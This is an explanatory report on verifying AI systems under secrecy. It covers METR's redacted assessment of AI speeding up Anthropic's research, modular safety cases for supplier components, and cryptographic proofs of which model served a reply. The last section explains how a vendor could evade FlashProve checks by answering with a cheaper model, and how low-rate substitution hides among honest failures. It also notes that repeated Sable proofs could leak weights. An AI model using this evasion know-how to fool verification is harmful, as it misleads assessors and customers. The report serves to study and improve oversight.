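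*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received from Anthropic. The list includes measurements from each stage of training, the compute used in each area, test scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup, and forecasts for a future model. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but the access still exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records and staff.

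#### The estimate and its range

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3.

Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of which models to include or how to model task difficulty. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about difficulty, and METR thought most of these assumptions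 fitted the data about equally well.

Other comparisons also leave room for doubt. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. However, scores from newer unreleased models made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump.

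METR estimated that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. If the rate doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the models would have improved at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before, but it thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another described trying many ideas that people would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement.

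In informal Slack polls, staff also estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, on average, at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figures of 12 and 2 are compatible, since someone who writes code 12 times faster may still wait a week for a training run, and many quick experiments lead nowhere.

#### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed which important supporting evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

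According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that would stop research from getting faster, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. METR reported that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This may be the report's most important finding, because a speedup that soon levels off is much less dangerous than one that continues. But readers can't check the redacted analysis for mistakes, so anyone who uses the finding in a safety case has to rely on METR's authority.

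METR was able to publish an analysis that included Anthropic's internal models, which gave readers information they could not have worked out alone. Mowshowitz points out that including these models refutes an argument someone could make from the released models alone, that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace.

According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure how to put it together. A reader who saw everything might therefore end up more or less confident than METR. Mowshowitz is less cautious and infers roughly that the hidden evidence is stronger than what METR published, because the public case is only the part METR was allowed to make. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

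### A factor of two in two versions

The assessment also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarised the public version on 14 August. According to that summary, AI wrote a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and significantly sped up its research, but the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled its research speed.

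The private version contained a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought it was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had the private version, calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

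The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's best estimate. But 1.97 is only 1.5 percent short of 2, and nobody can measure research speed that precisely. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be a little under one half. Anthropic thought an overestimate more likely, which lowers the chance, but it evidently still considered a figure above 2 plausible. Someone who read only the public version wouldn't have known that, and couldn't have told an estimate of 1.97 from one of 1.2.

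Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models, includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when progress is, or looks set to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. Cotra reads the public report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written that week, in the filing companies make before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

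Cotra's reading is reasonable but not certain. METR measured against the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much. If Anthropic was slow for part of METR's period, a doubling by METR's measure could be less than a doubling by the policy's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, is more guarded. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

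In August, an outsider therefore had much less reason to ask about that threshold than someone with the private report. A competitor would have learned almost nothing about how to speed up its own research from reading "roughly two, and possibly more". Anthropic seems to have accepted this by November, since METR could then publish both the 1.97 figure and the sentence about exceeding two. The public got the information nearly three months late, a long delay if research really is moving twice as fast.

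### Cotra's case for public evidence

Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only their verdicts. Readers would still have to trust that an assessor such as METR was not lying, but they could study the evidence and form their own judgement on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on the assessor's.

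The argument is that financial auditors can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. An assessor who announces that a claim has passed is therefore offering an opinion, and other researchers need the evidence to disagree with it.

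Cotra expects three benefits from publication. AI companies would learn how their competitors handle problems such as monitoring, in enough detail to try the same methods. They now learn this mostly from public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could help set safety standards. Everyone could also judge the assessors, which is hard when they publish only a verdict, because a careless or overfriendly investigation then looks much like a good one.

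The November assessment supports the part of this argument about judgement. METR's team was not unanimous, the main estimate depended on technical choices, and the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so a second group of experts might well reach a different answer. Readers would have lost less by relying on METR if all the evidence had supported the same conclusion.

Cotra accepts that redactions for intellectual property make complete openness impossible, but METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack came closer to this than most. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the findings roughly as well as METR's own staff. That investigation concerned how some agents behaved in one incident. An assessment of how fast a company improves its models will be harder to publish in the same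 detail because it deals with the company's most valuable methods.

### Trade secret or information hazard

Anthropic said its redactions to METR removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, defended them publicly. Brinsa, citing an Associated Press story, reports that he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. White conceded the same in the letter to Parliament and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

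"Commercially sensitive" and "useful to rivals" can be separate reasons for Anthropic to withhold information, though in most industries they are the same reason. They can differ here because Amodei has publicly urged AI companies to slow down. If AI is already advancing too fast for anyone to manage safely, a technique that speeds up research is an information hazard, and a company should hesitate to publish it even if it could earn nothing from keeping it secret. The same redaction can therefore both protect Anthropic's lead and slow a dangerous race.

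Outsiders can't tell from the redactions which reason mattered more. Anthropic gives up little by withholding a profitable secret, so it would probably have done so whatever it believed about safety. A company concerned only about the hazard would also limit its own use of the technique. White's letter mentions voluntary steps of this kind and Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Those are better evidence of concern about safety than the redactions are, because they could require the company to give something up. Byrne instead concluded from the letter that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns about AI firms putting competition ahead of public safety.

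The hazard argument also conflicts with Cotra's. Cotra wants companies to read about each other's work because they would copy good safety practices, while Anthropic worries that they would copy faster research methods. Both are probably right about how companies learn, so whether to publish a particular piece of evidence depends on what companies would learn from it. For example, a rival could learn a lot from records of how Anthropic divides its compute between stages of training, but most other readers would learn little, so there is a good case for redacting those records.

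The bottleneck analysis is the hardest case, and the one where Anthropic's reply is strongest, because the vendor's secret and the assessor's evidence overlap. A rival that knew what was slowing Anthropic down, or what had stopped slowing it down, would know where to spend its own money. A government would need the same information to judge whether research would keep accelerating.

Even so, secrecy might not slow the race. Mowshowitz thinks the assessment convinced many people that powerful AI is closer than they had believed. If the missing evidence would lead governments to impose limits, publishing it could slow AI development more than it helped any one rival. If governments did nothing, publishing it would help rivals without making anyone safer. Whether governments would act is a political question, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer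 redactions but was willing to accept them in order to get a report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the rest.

Anthropic could let a second assessor read the same evidence as METR and say whether it reached the same conclusions. This would test METR's judgement without revealing anything new to rivals. It would give the public some of what Cotra wants from evidence, though outside scientists still couldn't build on it. Anthropic could also release details later, once competitors had less to gain from them, but even a few months may be too long for anyone who hopes to influence the next model.

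Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reports that Byrne's first letter, on 27 November, gave Anthropic the choice of supplying the full report or justifying each redaction separately. White's reply gave one reason for all the redactions. Separate reasons would have shown which redactions protected a research method and which only withheld a number, and could have done so without revealing the method or the number.

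## Building a safety case around a supplier's secrets

METR could at least ask Anthropic's staff questions. A company that builds AI into its own product often has less access. It may buy a component from a supplier and then have to show that the whole product is safe without knowing how the supplier made the component.

Standard contracts have given such buyers little help. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) examined the terms of five AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All five sold their services "as is", disclaimed any warranty of quality, reliability or accuracy, and refused liability for most kinds of damage. A large customer may negotiate better terms, but a small one on terms like these has no promise from the supplier to use in its safety case.

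### Guarantees and assumptions

A modular safety case consists of parts that different firms own. Each supplier guarantees certain properties of its component under certain assumptions, and the buyer argues from those guarantees without seeing how the supplier justified them. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, write such a contract as a pair:

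K = (A, G)

The contract pairs A, a list of assumptions about everything outside the component, with G, the guarantee. The supplier meets the contract if G holds whenever every assumption in A holds. If the buyer breaks an assumption, the guarantee no longer applies.

McGeorge and Glomsrud work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, and secrecy was one of their reasons for using modules. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025), they describe trying to write a single safety case for a ferry that steers itself. The argument needed too many steps, and the firms responsible for different parts were "not necessarily interested in disclosing all details to each other". They therefore divided the navigation system into three components:

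- The awareness system guarantees data about the ferry and nearby obstacles, on assumptions about what obstacles in those waters are like.
- The planning system guarantees a next position that keeps the ferry safe, assuming that it receives data on all obstacles.
- The positioning system guarantees that it will move the ferry to that position.

The positioning system includes thrusters, a power supply and its own controls. It had already been through assurance and had a good record, so the team could ignore its internal workings and concentrate on how the three components worked together.

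The safety case also needs an argument for each join, the point where one component's guarantee has to satisfy another's assumption. McGeorge and Glomsrud ask whether each component's guarantee could fail even if all its assumptions are true, and whether the guarantee at each join could be true while the assumption that depends on it is false. On the ferry, the planning system needs data on all obstacles, but the awareness system's guarantee is based on a description of typical ones. A kind of boat missing from that description could go undetected without either component breaking its contract. The engineers could improve the awareness system or redesign the ferry so that the planning system can assume less. Either way, the firms have to discuss what their components can do, but not how they built them.

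Keeping the joins separate also limits the work when a supplier replaces a component, because the buyer can recheck the joins to the new component without revising its own module. But the buyer has to know about the change, and Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers of large language models may update them without notice.

### Hidden modules

A buyer that sees only the guarantee has to trust the supplier's argument for it. ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, discussed this at a workshop with experts from industry, accident insurers, and workplace safety and standards bodies. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) reports that companies were worried about intellectual property, because the project wanted suppliers, manufacturers and operators to build one safety case together. A supplier could try to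 protect its secrets by hiding the inside of its module. Adler and Klaes accept this but say it "has its limits", because organisations know different things and so are not equally able to review an argument and find objections to it.

Their example of a component that detects workers with an infrared camera shows why. The component works only if the camera can pick up workers' body heat through their clothing. The supplier knows about this limit, while the factory may know that some of its staff wear thick insulated suits. Neither firm has enough information to notice the danger if the assumption stays inside a hidden argument. If the supplier states it, the factory can see the conflict and restrict the clothing or choose another sensor.

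A supplier can therefore hide its methods but should disclose its assumptions. Someone other than the supplier should still read the hidden argument, in case the supplier has overlooked an assumption. That may be hard to arrange. The workshop found that very few people know both safety engineering and data science well, and that auditors lack objective criteria for deciding whether a safety case is good enough.

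In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) suggest "assurance contracts" that would make each party legally accountable for the claims in its module, such as a claim that it has not falsified evidence. This would be a big change from selling a model "as is". A supplier that has to pay for a false guarantee has a reason to check it first, though it would probably also guarantee less.

### Parts made for an unknown car

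Carmakers have used a similar approach for years. A company that wants to sell a microcontroller to many carmakers can't know what each will use it for. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, the company can develop it as a "safety element out of context". ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2012) gives non-binding guidance on the practice.

The supplier guesses what a typical car would require of the part and develops it to meet those requirements. It also chooses a safety level, from A to D (the strictest), and does the checks that level requires. It then writes a safety manual listing the requirements and its assumptions about how the part will be used. In one such manual, the chipmaker Microchip tells buyers that they must fulfil all the assumptions of use.

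*Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), by the German industry association ZVEI, describes what the buyer must then do. The buyer must check that the requirements the supplier guessed match those of the actual car, and that the car meets the supplier's assumptions. If either check fails, the buyer must add safety measures or find another part. It must also follow the manual or justify any departure from it. The buyer remains responsible for the safety of the combination, and ZVEI warns that buyers can easily overlook the effort involved.

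ZVEI's example of a steering lock shows how a firm can guard against faults in a component whose workings it can't see, although the example isn't about a bought part. The lock must never engage while the car is moving, and its software gets the car's speed from another unit. If that unit wrongly reports a speed of zero, the steering could lock on the motorway. ZVEI therefore accepts a reading of zero only if the message passes a check for corruption, and requires level D for the speed signal itself. Neither measure requires the lock's designers to know how the other unit calculates speed.

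A supplier of ordinary software can keep its code secret and point to the software's safety level. This works less well for AI components. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) now covers AI in mass-produced vehicles, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that the ISO document shifts the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tools. Much of the evidence for any safety level given to an AI component would come from the training data, which is often what the supplier most wants to hide.

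Image classifiers' error rates are also too high. Adler and Klaes note that the general industrial standard for safety electronics allows a function at its strictest level to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 uses. Typical image classifiers misclassify between one in 10 and one in 1,000 images, so even a very good one fails at least ten times too often. A buyer therefore has to ask how often the classifier is wrong, and on which images, because it can't simply ask for one that meets the strictest level.

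### Secrets that only the regulator sees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a supplier keep a secret from the buyer and still have an outsider check it. The FDA's *Device Master Files* explains that a supplier may be willing to reveal how it makes a component to the agency but not to the device's manufacturer. The supplier can send the information directly to the FDA in a master file and give the manufacturer a letter authorising the agency to consult the file. The manufacturer then includes the letter in its own application.

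The federal regulation (eCFR) allows a master file to describe a facility, process, methodology or component used to make a device. The FDA also accepts clinical study data. An account of how a supplier trained and tested a classifier seems to qualify. The FDA sets no specific list of contents, so the supplier would have to work out what a reviewer needs to know about its training data.

The arrangement partly answers the workshop's objection, because an FDA reviewer can read both the supplier's secrets and the manufacturer's plans for using the component. But the manufacturer has no way to check the supplier's file, even though an incomplete or inaccurate one can harm its application. The manufacturer also learns nothing from the file that would help it watch for problems after the device goes on sale.

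The supplier takes on obligations too. It can't withdraw its authorisation once the FDA has relied on the file to approve the manufacturer's application. The FDA also says the supplier must tell the manufacturer before changing the component, because otherwise the manufacturer might sell a device that differs from the one the agency approved. This would constrain an AI company that updates its models every few months.

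A master file isn't automatically secret either. People can request it under freedom of information law, and the FDA decides whether the contents qualify as trade secrets or confidential commercial information. The law firm Mintz (2025) warns device companies that they can no longer count on protection by default. A supplier should mark the passages it considers secret when it files them.

### An image classifier with secret training data

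Suppose a company makes a portable X-ray machine for hospitals and wants it to spot collapsed lungs, so that doctors see the most urgent scans first. It buys a classifier from a supplier that won't disclose its training data. The maker could start by asking for these guarantees, in which the figures are invented:

| Guarantee | Assumptions behind it | Why the maker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags at most 10% of other scans | Adult patients and scans in a standard file format | To estimate how many urgent patients the device will miss |
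| It performs as well for each patient group on an agreed list | The maker has listed the groups its hospitals treat | A good average can hide bad results for a small group |
| It gives a warning when a scan is unsuitable | Staff respond to warnings | So that a doctor can take over |
| The maker's test scans were not in the training data | The maker says where its scans came from | So that a high score doesn't just reflect memory |
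| Nobody can extract patients' details from the classifier | The maker doesn't retrain it | To protect the people whose scans the supplier used |
| The supplier won't change the classifier without notice | The maker installs only approved versions | So that test results stay valid |

None of these would help a competitor build a classifier, so the supplier has little reason to refuse on grounds of secrecy. It may still refuse because it doesn't know whether they are true. If it does, the maker has to decide how much other evidence can make up for not seeing the training data.

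#### Tests on the maker's own patients

The maker can run the classifier on scans from hospitals that will use the device. Suppose it collects scans from 1,000 patients with collapsed lungs, and the classifier detects the condition in 970. Allowing for chance, its true detection rate is probably between 96 and 98 percent. This is good evidence for the 95 percent guarantee, and arguably better than the supplier's own results, because the scans come from the hospitals and machines the device will be used with.

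Suppose that one in 500 patients with a collapsed lung has scars from an unusual operation, that no such patient appeared in the training data, and that the classifier misses all of them. The maker would expect only two of these patients among its 1,000, and there is about a 14 percent chance (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) that it has none. Even if it has two, they are only two of the 30 patients the classifier missed, and their shared scars may go unnoticed. If the device then scans 100,000 people with collapsed lungs, it will miss about 200 for this reason.

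The maker would need about 1,500 patients to be 95 percent sure of including at least one with the scars. If it knew about the gap in the training data, it could collect 50 scans from such patients and find the fault in an afternoon. A gap doesn't always cause failures, since a classifier may work well on patients unlike any in its training data. The maker would therefore use the training records to decide where to test, but would still need to run the tests to find out whether the gap matters.

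#### Certificates and laboratory reports

The supplier could offer a certificate that it follows a recognised standard for managing AI development. The certificate might show that the supplier has a procedure for checking whether its training data cover the right patients, but not that the data do cover them. Navaie (2026) makes a similar point about AI safety research in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, arguing that an organisation could comply fully with the main AI management standards and still produce research without reporting its negative results or allowing independent checks.

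An independent laboratory could do more if the supplier let it examine the training data in confidence. The maker could send the laboratory a list of patient groups and X-ray machines, and the laboratory could report whether the data contained none, a few or many examples of each. This would show the maker where to concentrate its tests without revealing much to a rival. The laboratory would find the gap in the example only if the unusual operation were on the list. The maker should write the list because its doctors are more likely than the laboratory to think of that operation.

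The supplier's record of known failures would also be useful. Navaie argues that the 0.1 percent of cases a system gets wrong are more informative than a score of 99.9 percent, because a safety claim has to rule out those failures. A supplier can describe the scans its classifier gets wrong without disclosing its training scans.

#### Monitoring in use

Once the device is on sale, the maker can check whether the claims in its safety case remain true. Adler and Klaes recommend attaching a measurement to each claim. For example, the maker could track how often doctors find a collapsed lung on a scan that the device did not flag. It could also install a separate monitor that reacts to failures immediately. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes one for cars that switches the system to a safe state when it detects that an AI component has failed. For the X-ray machine, that might mean stopping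 the sorting and asking a doctor to look at all the scans promptly.

Rare failures take a long time to show up. A hospital that treats 250 collapsed lungs a year would see a patient with the unusual scars about once every two years and would probably attribute the miss to bad luck. A maker that collected reports from 100 such hospitals would have about 50 cases a year and could find the pattern, but only after the device had missed some of these patients. An automatic monitor might not help, because it reacts only to failures it can detect, and the missed scans may appear normal.

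#### What remains unknown

Even with all of this evidence, the maker can't rule out a rare failure caused by a gap nobody thought of. Navaie says no finite set of tests can fully establish the safety of a general-purpose AI system, because the range of possible inputs is effectively unlimited. A classifier for chest X-rays has a much narrower job, but the maker still can't test it on every kind of patient. Access to the training data would reduce the problem but not remove it, because someone would still have to notice what was missing.

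The maker therefore has an open defeater, a doubt that could undermine its argument, and should design the device so that the doubt matters less. Adler and Klaes want developers to reduce the consequences of a model's failures, for instance with plausibility checks, before they argue about its error rate. If the classifier can only move a scan forward in the queue, and a doctor still reads every scan, a patient it misses should wait no longer than one whose scan nobody sorted. The maker can defend that claim without seeing any training data, but its case would be much harder to make if the device sent patients home.

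Some buyers limit their safety case to the parts of a system they control. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses the example of RobotCorp, a firm that relies on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write and submit software changes. RobotCorp assures the version it has configured, with its own surrounding software and permissions, but treats the model Google supplies as part of the outside world, like the internet. This accurately reflects what the firm has checked, but the safety case still depends on the model, so a reader has to ask whether anyone else has assured it.

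### Layers of disclosure

Burr and Leslie suggest presenting a safety case in layers, with sensitive material for the people who need it and a plain-language version for everyone else. They add that independent auditors would need the capacity to examine the sensitive parts. The US already uses a similar arrangement for medical devices. The FDA reads the supplier's master file, while the device maker sees only its own application. For devices that need full premarket approval, the FDA must also publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness data behind its decision.

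Navaie proposes a ladder with four levels of disclosure. It is meant for research on AI safety, but it can be applied to the classifier:

| Level | What Navaie would release | What the supplier might release |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, test methods, overall results and a summary of what is uncertain | Accuracy for each patient group and how it measured it |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without sensitive details such as model weights, and with a record of the reason | A report on the training data that leaves out the hospitals' names |
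| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to approved outsiders under agreed terms | The training data, to the laboratory |
| L3, delayed release | The fact that something is missing and the reason now, and the material later | Details of the training data once a new model has replaced this one |

The ladder separates evidence about whether a system is safe from information about how to build it. Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish their trial plans and data on side effects. The comparison suits the classifier fairly well, with one important difference. A drug trial tests the finished product on patients, so its results mean much the same regardless of who made the drug or how, but a classifier's test results are much weaker evidence if the test scans were also in its training data. The maker therefore needs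 to know at least whether the supplier trained the classifier on those scans.

Anyone who withholds material under the ladder has to list what is missing, justify the decision, explain how approved people can get access and say when the decision will be reviewed. Readers can see from the list that there is a gap, as they can from METR's redaction summaries. For material that could be dangerous if published, Navaie wants a committee with at least one independent safety reviewer and normally an outside expert. Its members would sign a public record of the decision, and anyone who objected could ask for a second review by a committee in which at least half the members are new.

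Component suppliers would have trouble using this procedure for trade secrets. The committee has to record who might misuse the material and how much harm they could do, and it can't approve a restriction if the form is incomplete. A supplier worried only about competitors would have nothing to write and would need a different form.

Researchers also show little sign of already doing what L2 is designed to make possible. In Navaie's pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. The sample is small and only one person classified the papers, but such checks are evidently not routine.

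### Hazards between the modules

Critics of modular safety cases object that a system can be dangerous even when every module works, because of how the modules interact. McGeorge and Glomsrud take an example from Koopman and Widen's work on self-driving car safety. Robotaxis have repeatedly got in the way of emergency services. A safety case that covers only the car will miss this problem, because a robotaxi can protect its passengers and everyone near it and still delay a fire engine on its way to someone miles away.

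The objection is stronger for AI because, as Lee and colleagues say, nobody can judge a model's safety apart from the system around it. A supplier that tests its model in isolation may give a guarantee in good faith that doesn't hold in the buyer's product.

The X-ray machine could miss patients when used with another product, even if both suppliers have tested their products and found nothing wrong. For example, the hospital's archive might compress scans to save space, and its supplier might guarantee that doctors will see no difference, but the compression could blur a faint line at the edge of the lung that the classifier relies on. Doctors may also start to leave unflagged scans until the end of the day, which would undermine the maker's argument that a missed patient waits no longer than before.

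Under McGeorge and Glomsrud's method, someone can assess each join separately and ask whether "no visible difference" is enough for the classifier. The buyer can also model the whole system, showing which people and components make decisions and what authority each has. They think such failures would be very hard to find without this model. For the X-ray machine, it would include the doctors and their queue. When the buyer finds a gap, it can negotiate with its suppliers over who should close it. For robotaxis, the city's transport system could require a guarantee that each car will stay out of emergency lanes.

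These are good replies where the suppliers have stated all their assumptions. None of them requires a supplier to reveal how it made its component, and the buyer is well placed to do the work because it brings the components together. But checking how the components fit together can only compare what the suppliers have written down. If the classifier's contract requires a standard file format and doesn't mention compression, the archive satisfies it and the check finds no problem. McGeorge and Glomsrud acknowledge that nobody can be sure a list of assumptions is complete without strong knowledge of the technology inside the component.

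Secrecy makes that knowledge harder to get, because the maker can't look for missing assumptions itself. But more disclosure might not be enough, since the supplier may not know that its classifier relies on the faint line. So the maker should also test the complete device in a working hospital, using scans that have passed through the archive and measuring how long patients wait when the classifier misses them.

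## Proving facts about a model without revealing it

The maker of the X-ray machine has to take its supplier's word for some guarantees. For example, it can't inspect the classifier to check that the supplier has kept a promise not to change it without notice. Cryptography and specially designed chips can let a buyer or assessor check a few such promises while the supplier keeps the classifier secret.

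### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment fixes a secret so that its owner can't change it later. The owner puts the secret through a public formula and publishes the result, a short string of characters. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write it as:

com = Commit(m; ρ)

Here m is the secret and ρ is a random number that the owner also keeps private. The commitment com must be hiding, meaning nobody can learn anything about m from com, and binding, meaning the owner can't find a different secret that fits the same com.

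The random number ρ matters because some secrets are easy to guess. Suppose a vendor commits to the cut-off score in its filtering recipe, a two-decimal figure from 0.00 to 1.00. Without ρ, a rival could try all 101 possibilities in the formula and see which one gives the published string. With ρ included, the rival would also have to guess a long random number.

A vendor can also commit to a million documents at once and later reveal just one. It computes a fingerprint of each document, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until only one is left, which it publishes. To prove that a document was in the collection, it shows the document and about 20 fingerprints, one for each round of pairing. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree.

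A commitment alone shows nothing about the secret. For that, the owner needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Ana says she can taste the difference between two wines, and Ben can't. Ben tosses a coin where Ana can't see it, pours her one of the two, and asks which it is. After 20 rounds, their game shows the three properties that such a proof needs:

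- Completeness means that a true statement passes if both sides follow the rules. Ana can taste the difference, so she gets every round right.
- Soundness means that a false statement almost never passes. If Ana were guessing, her chance of getting all 20 right would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.
- Zero knowledge means that the other side learns only that the statement is true. Ben is convinced, but he still can't tell the wines apart.

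For a language model, the vendor might prove that particular secret weights produce a particular reply to a given prompt. Checking each of the billions of steps in that calculation would take as long as running the model, so the vendor encodes the calculation as polynomials, which the assessor checks at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the assessor picks from N possible points, a false calculation has at most a d/N chance of passing a check. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that picks from about 2¹²⁴ values. Even for a degree of a million, the chance would be at most about 1 in 2¹⁰⁴.

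### Secure hardware

Secure hardware relies less on mathematics and more on trust in the chip's maker. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer", whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. When this inner computer starts, the chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key that never leaves the chip. Anyone who trusts the maker can check the signature to find out which program is running before sending it a secret.

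In one protocol, the vendor sends the model's encrypted weights to a chip, and the assessor sends an encrypted test. The chip runs the test and releases one overall score. It also signs a statement that ties the score to fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions, so the vendor can't later attach the score to a different model.

### Checking that the deployed model is the tested one

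Suppose a vendor claims that its model is no real help in making a chemical weapon, and an assessor wants the finding to remain tied to that model after release. They could proceed like this:

1. The vendor commits to the weights and publishes the commitment.
2. The assessor then chooses 200 questions that the vendor has not seen.
3. The vendor runs the model on them and returns the answers with a proof that the committed weights produced them. Alternatively, secure hardware runs the test and signs the score.
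4. The assessor publishes a report that identifies the model by its commitment, since a vendor can reuse a product name for different weights.
5. After release, a customer or assessor asks for a proof with a reply. If the vendor has switched to other weights, it should be unable to supply one.

The vendor needs to prove only a sample of its replies. Suppose it sends 1 percent of requests to a different model, and an assessor demands proofs for 300 replies chosen at random after they arrive. The chance that at least one came from the wrong model is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. When the vendor updates the model openly, it publishes a new commitment, and readers can see that the old report no longer applies.

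According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Vendors have reason to want such proof themselves because it could reveal an insider or intruder who has tampered with a model.

### The cost and reach of FlashProve

Until recently, the last step was impractical for large models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that hides the weights and proves about 110 tokens a second for the same model on one H100 chip, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds.

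Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving a reply takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing it. Few vendors could afford that for every reply, but proving one in 1,000 would add about 7 to 9 percent to the computing bill.

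By default, FlashProve also does not prove that a model generated a whole reply. Solberg, who developed the rival system Sable, points out that each proof normally checks only one token, the one the committed model rates most likely to come next. A cheaper model would often produce the same token. A vendor could therefore answer with the cheaper model, run the committed one afterwards and still produce a valid proof. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard.

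Another difficulty is that FlashProve doesn't check exactly the model a vendor would normally serve. Models usually calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of requests a chip handles together. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve uses a version of the model that works in whole numbers. On two sets of text, this version's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions.

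An honest vendor that served the ordinary version would therefore fail some checks. Suppose it fails 8 percent, while a vendor using a cheaper model fails 25 percent. In 200 checks, the assessor would expect about 16 failures from the honest vendor and 50 from the other, so the two would be easy to tell apart. But a vendor that used the cheaper model for only 1 percent of requests would look almost the same as the honest one.

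Two other systems published in November 2026 address parts of this problem:

- Sable proves the whole reply, including where it stops. A request of 4,096 tokens to a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 92 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so for now it suits open models.
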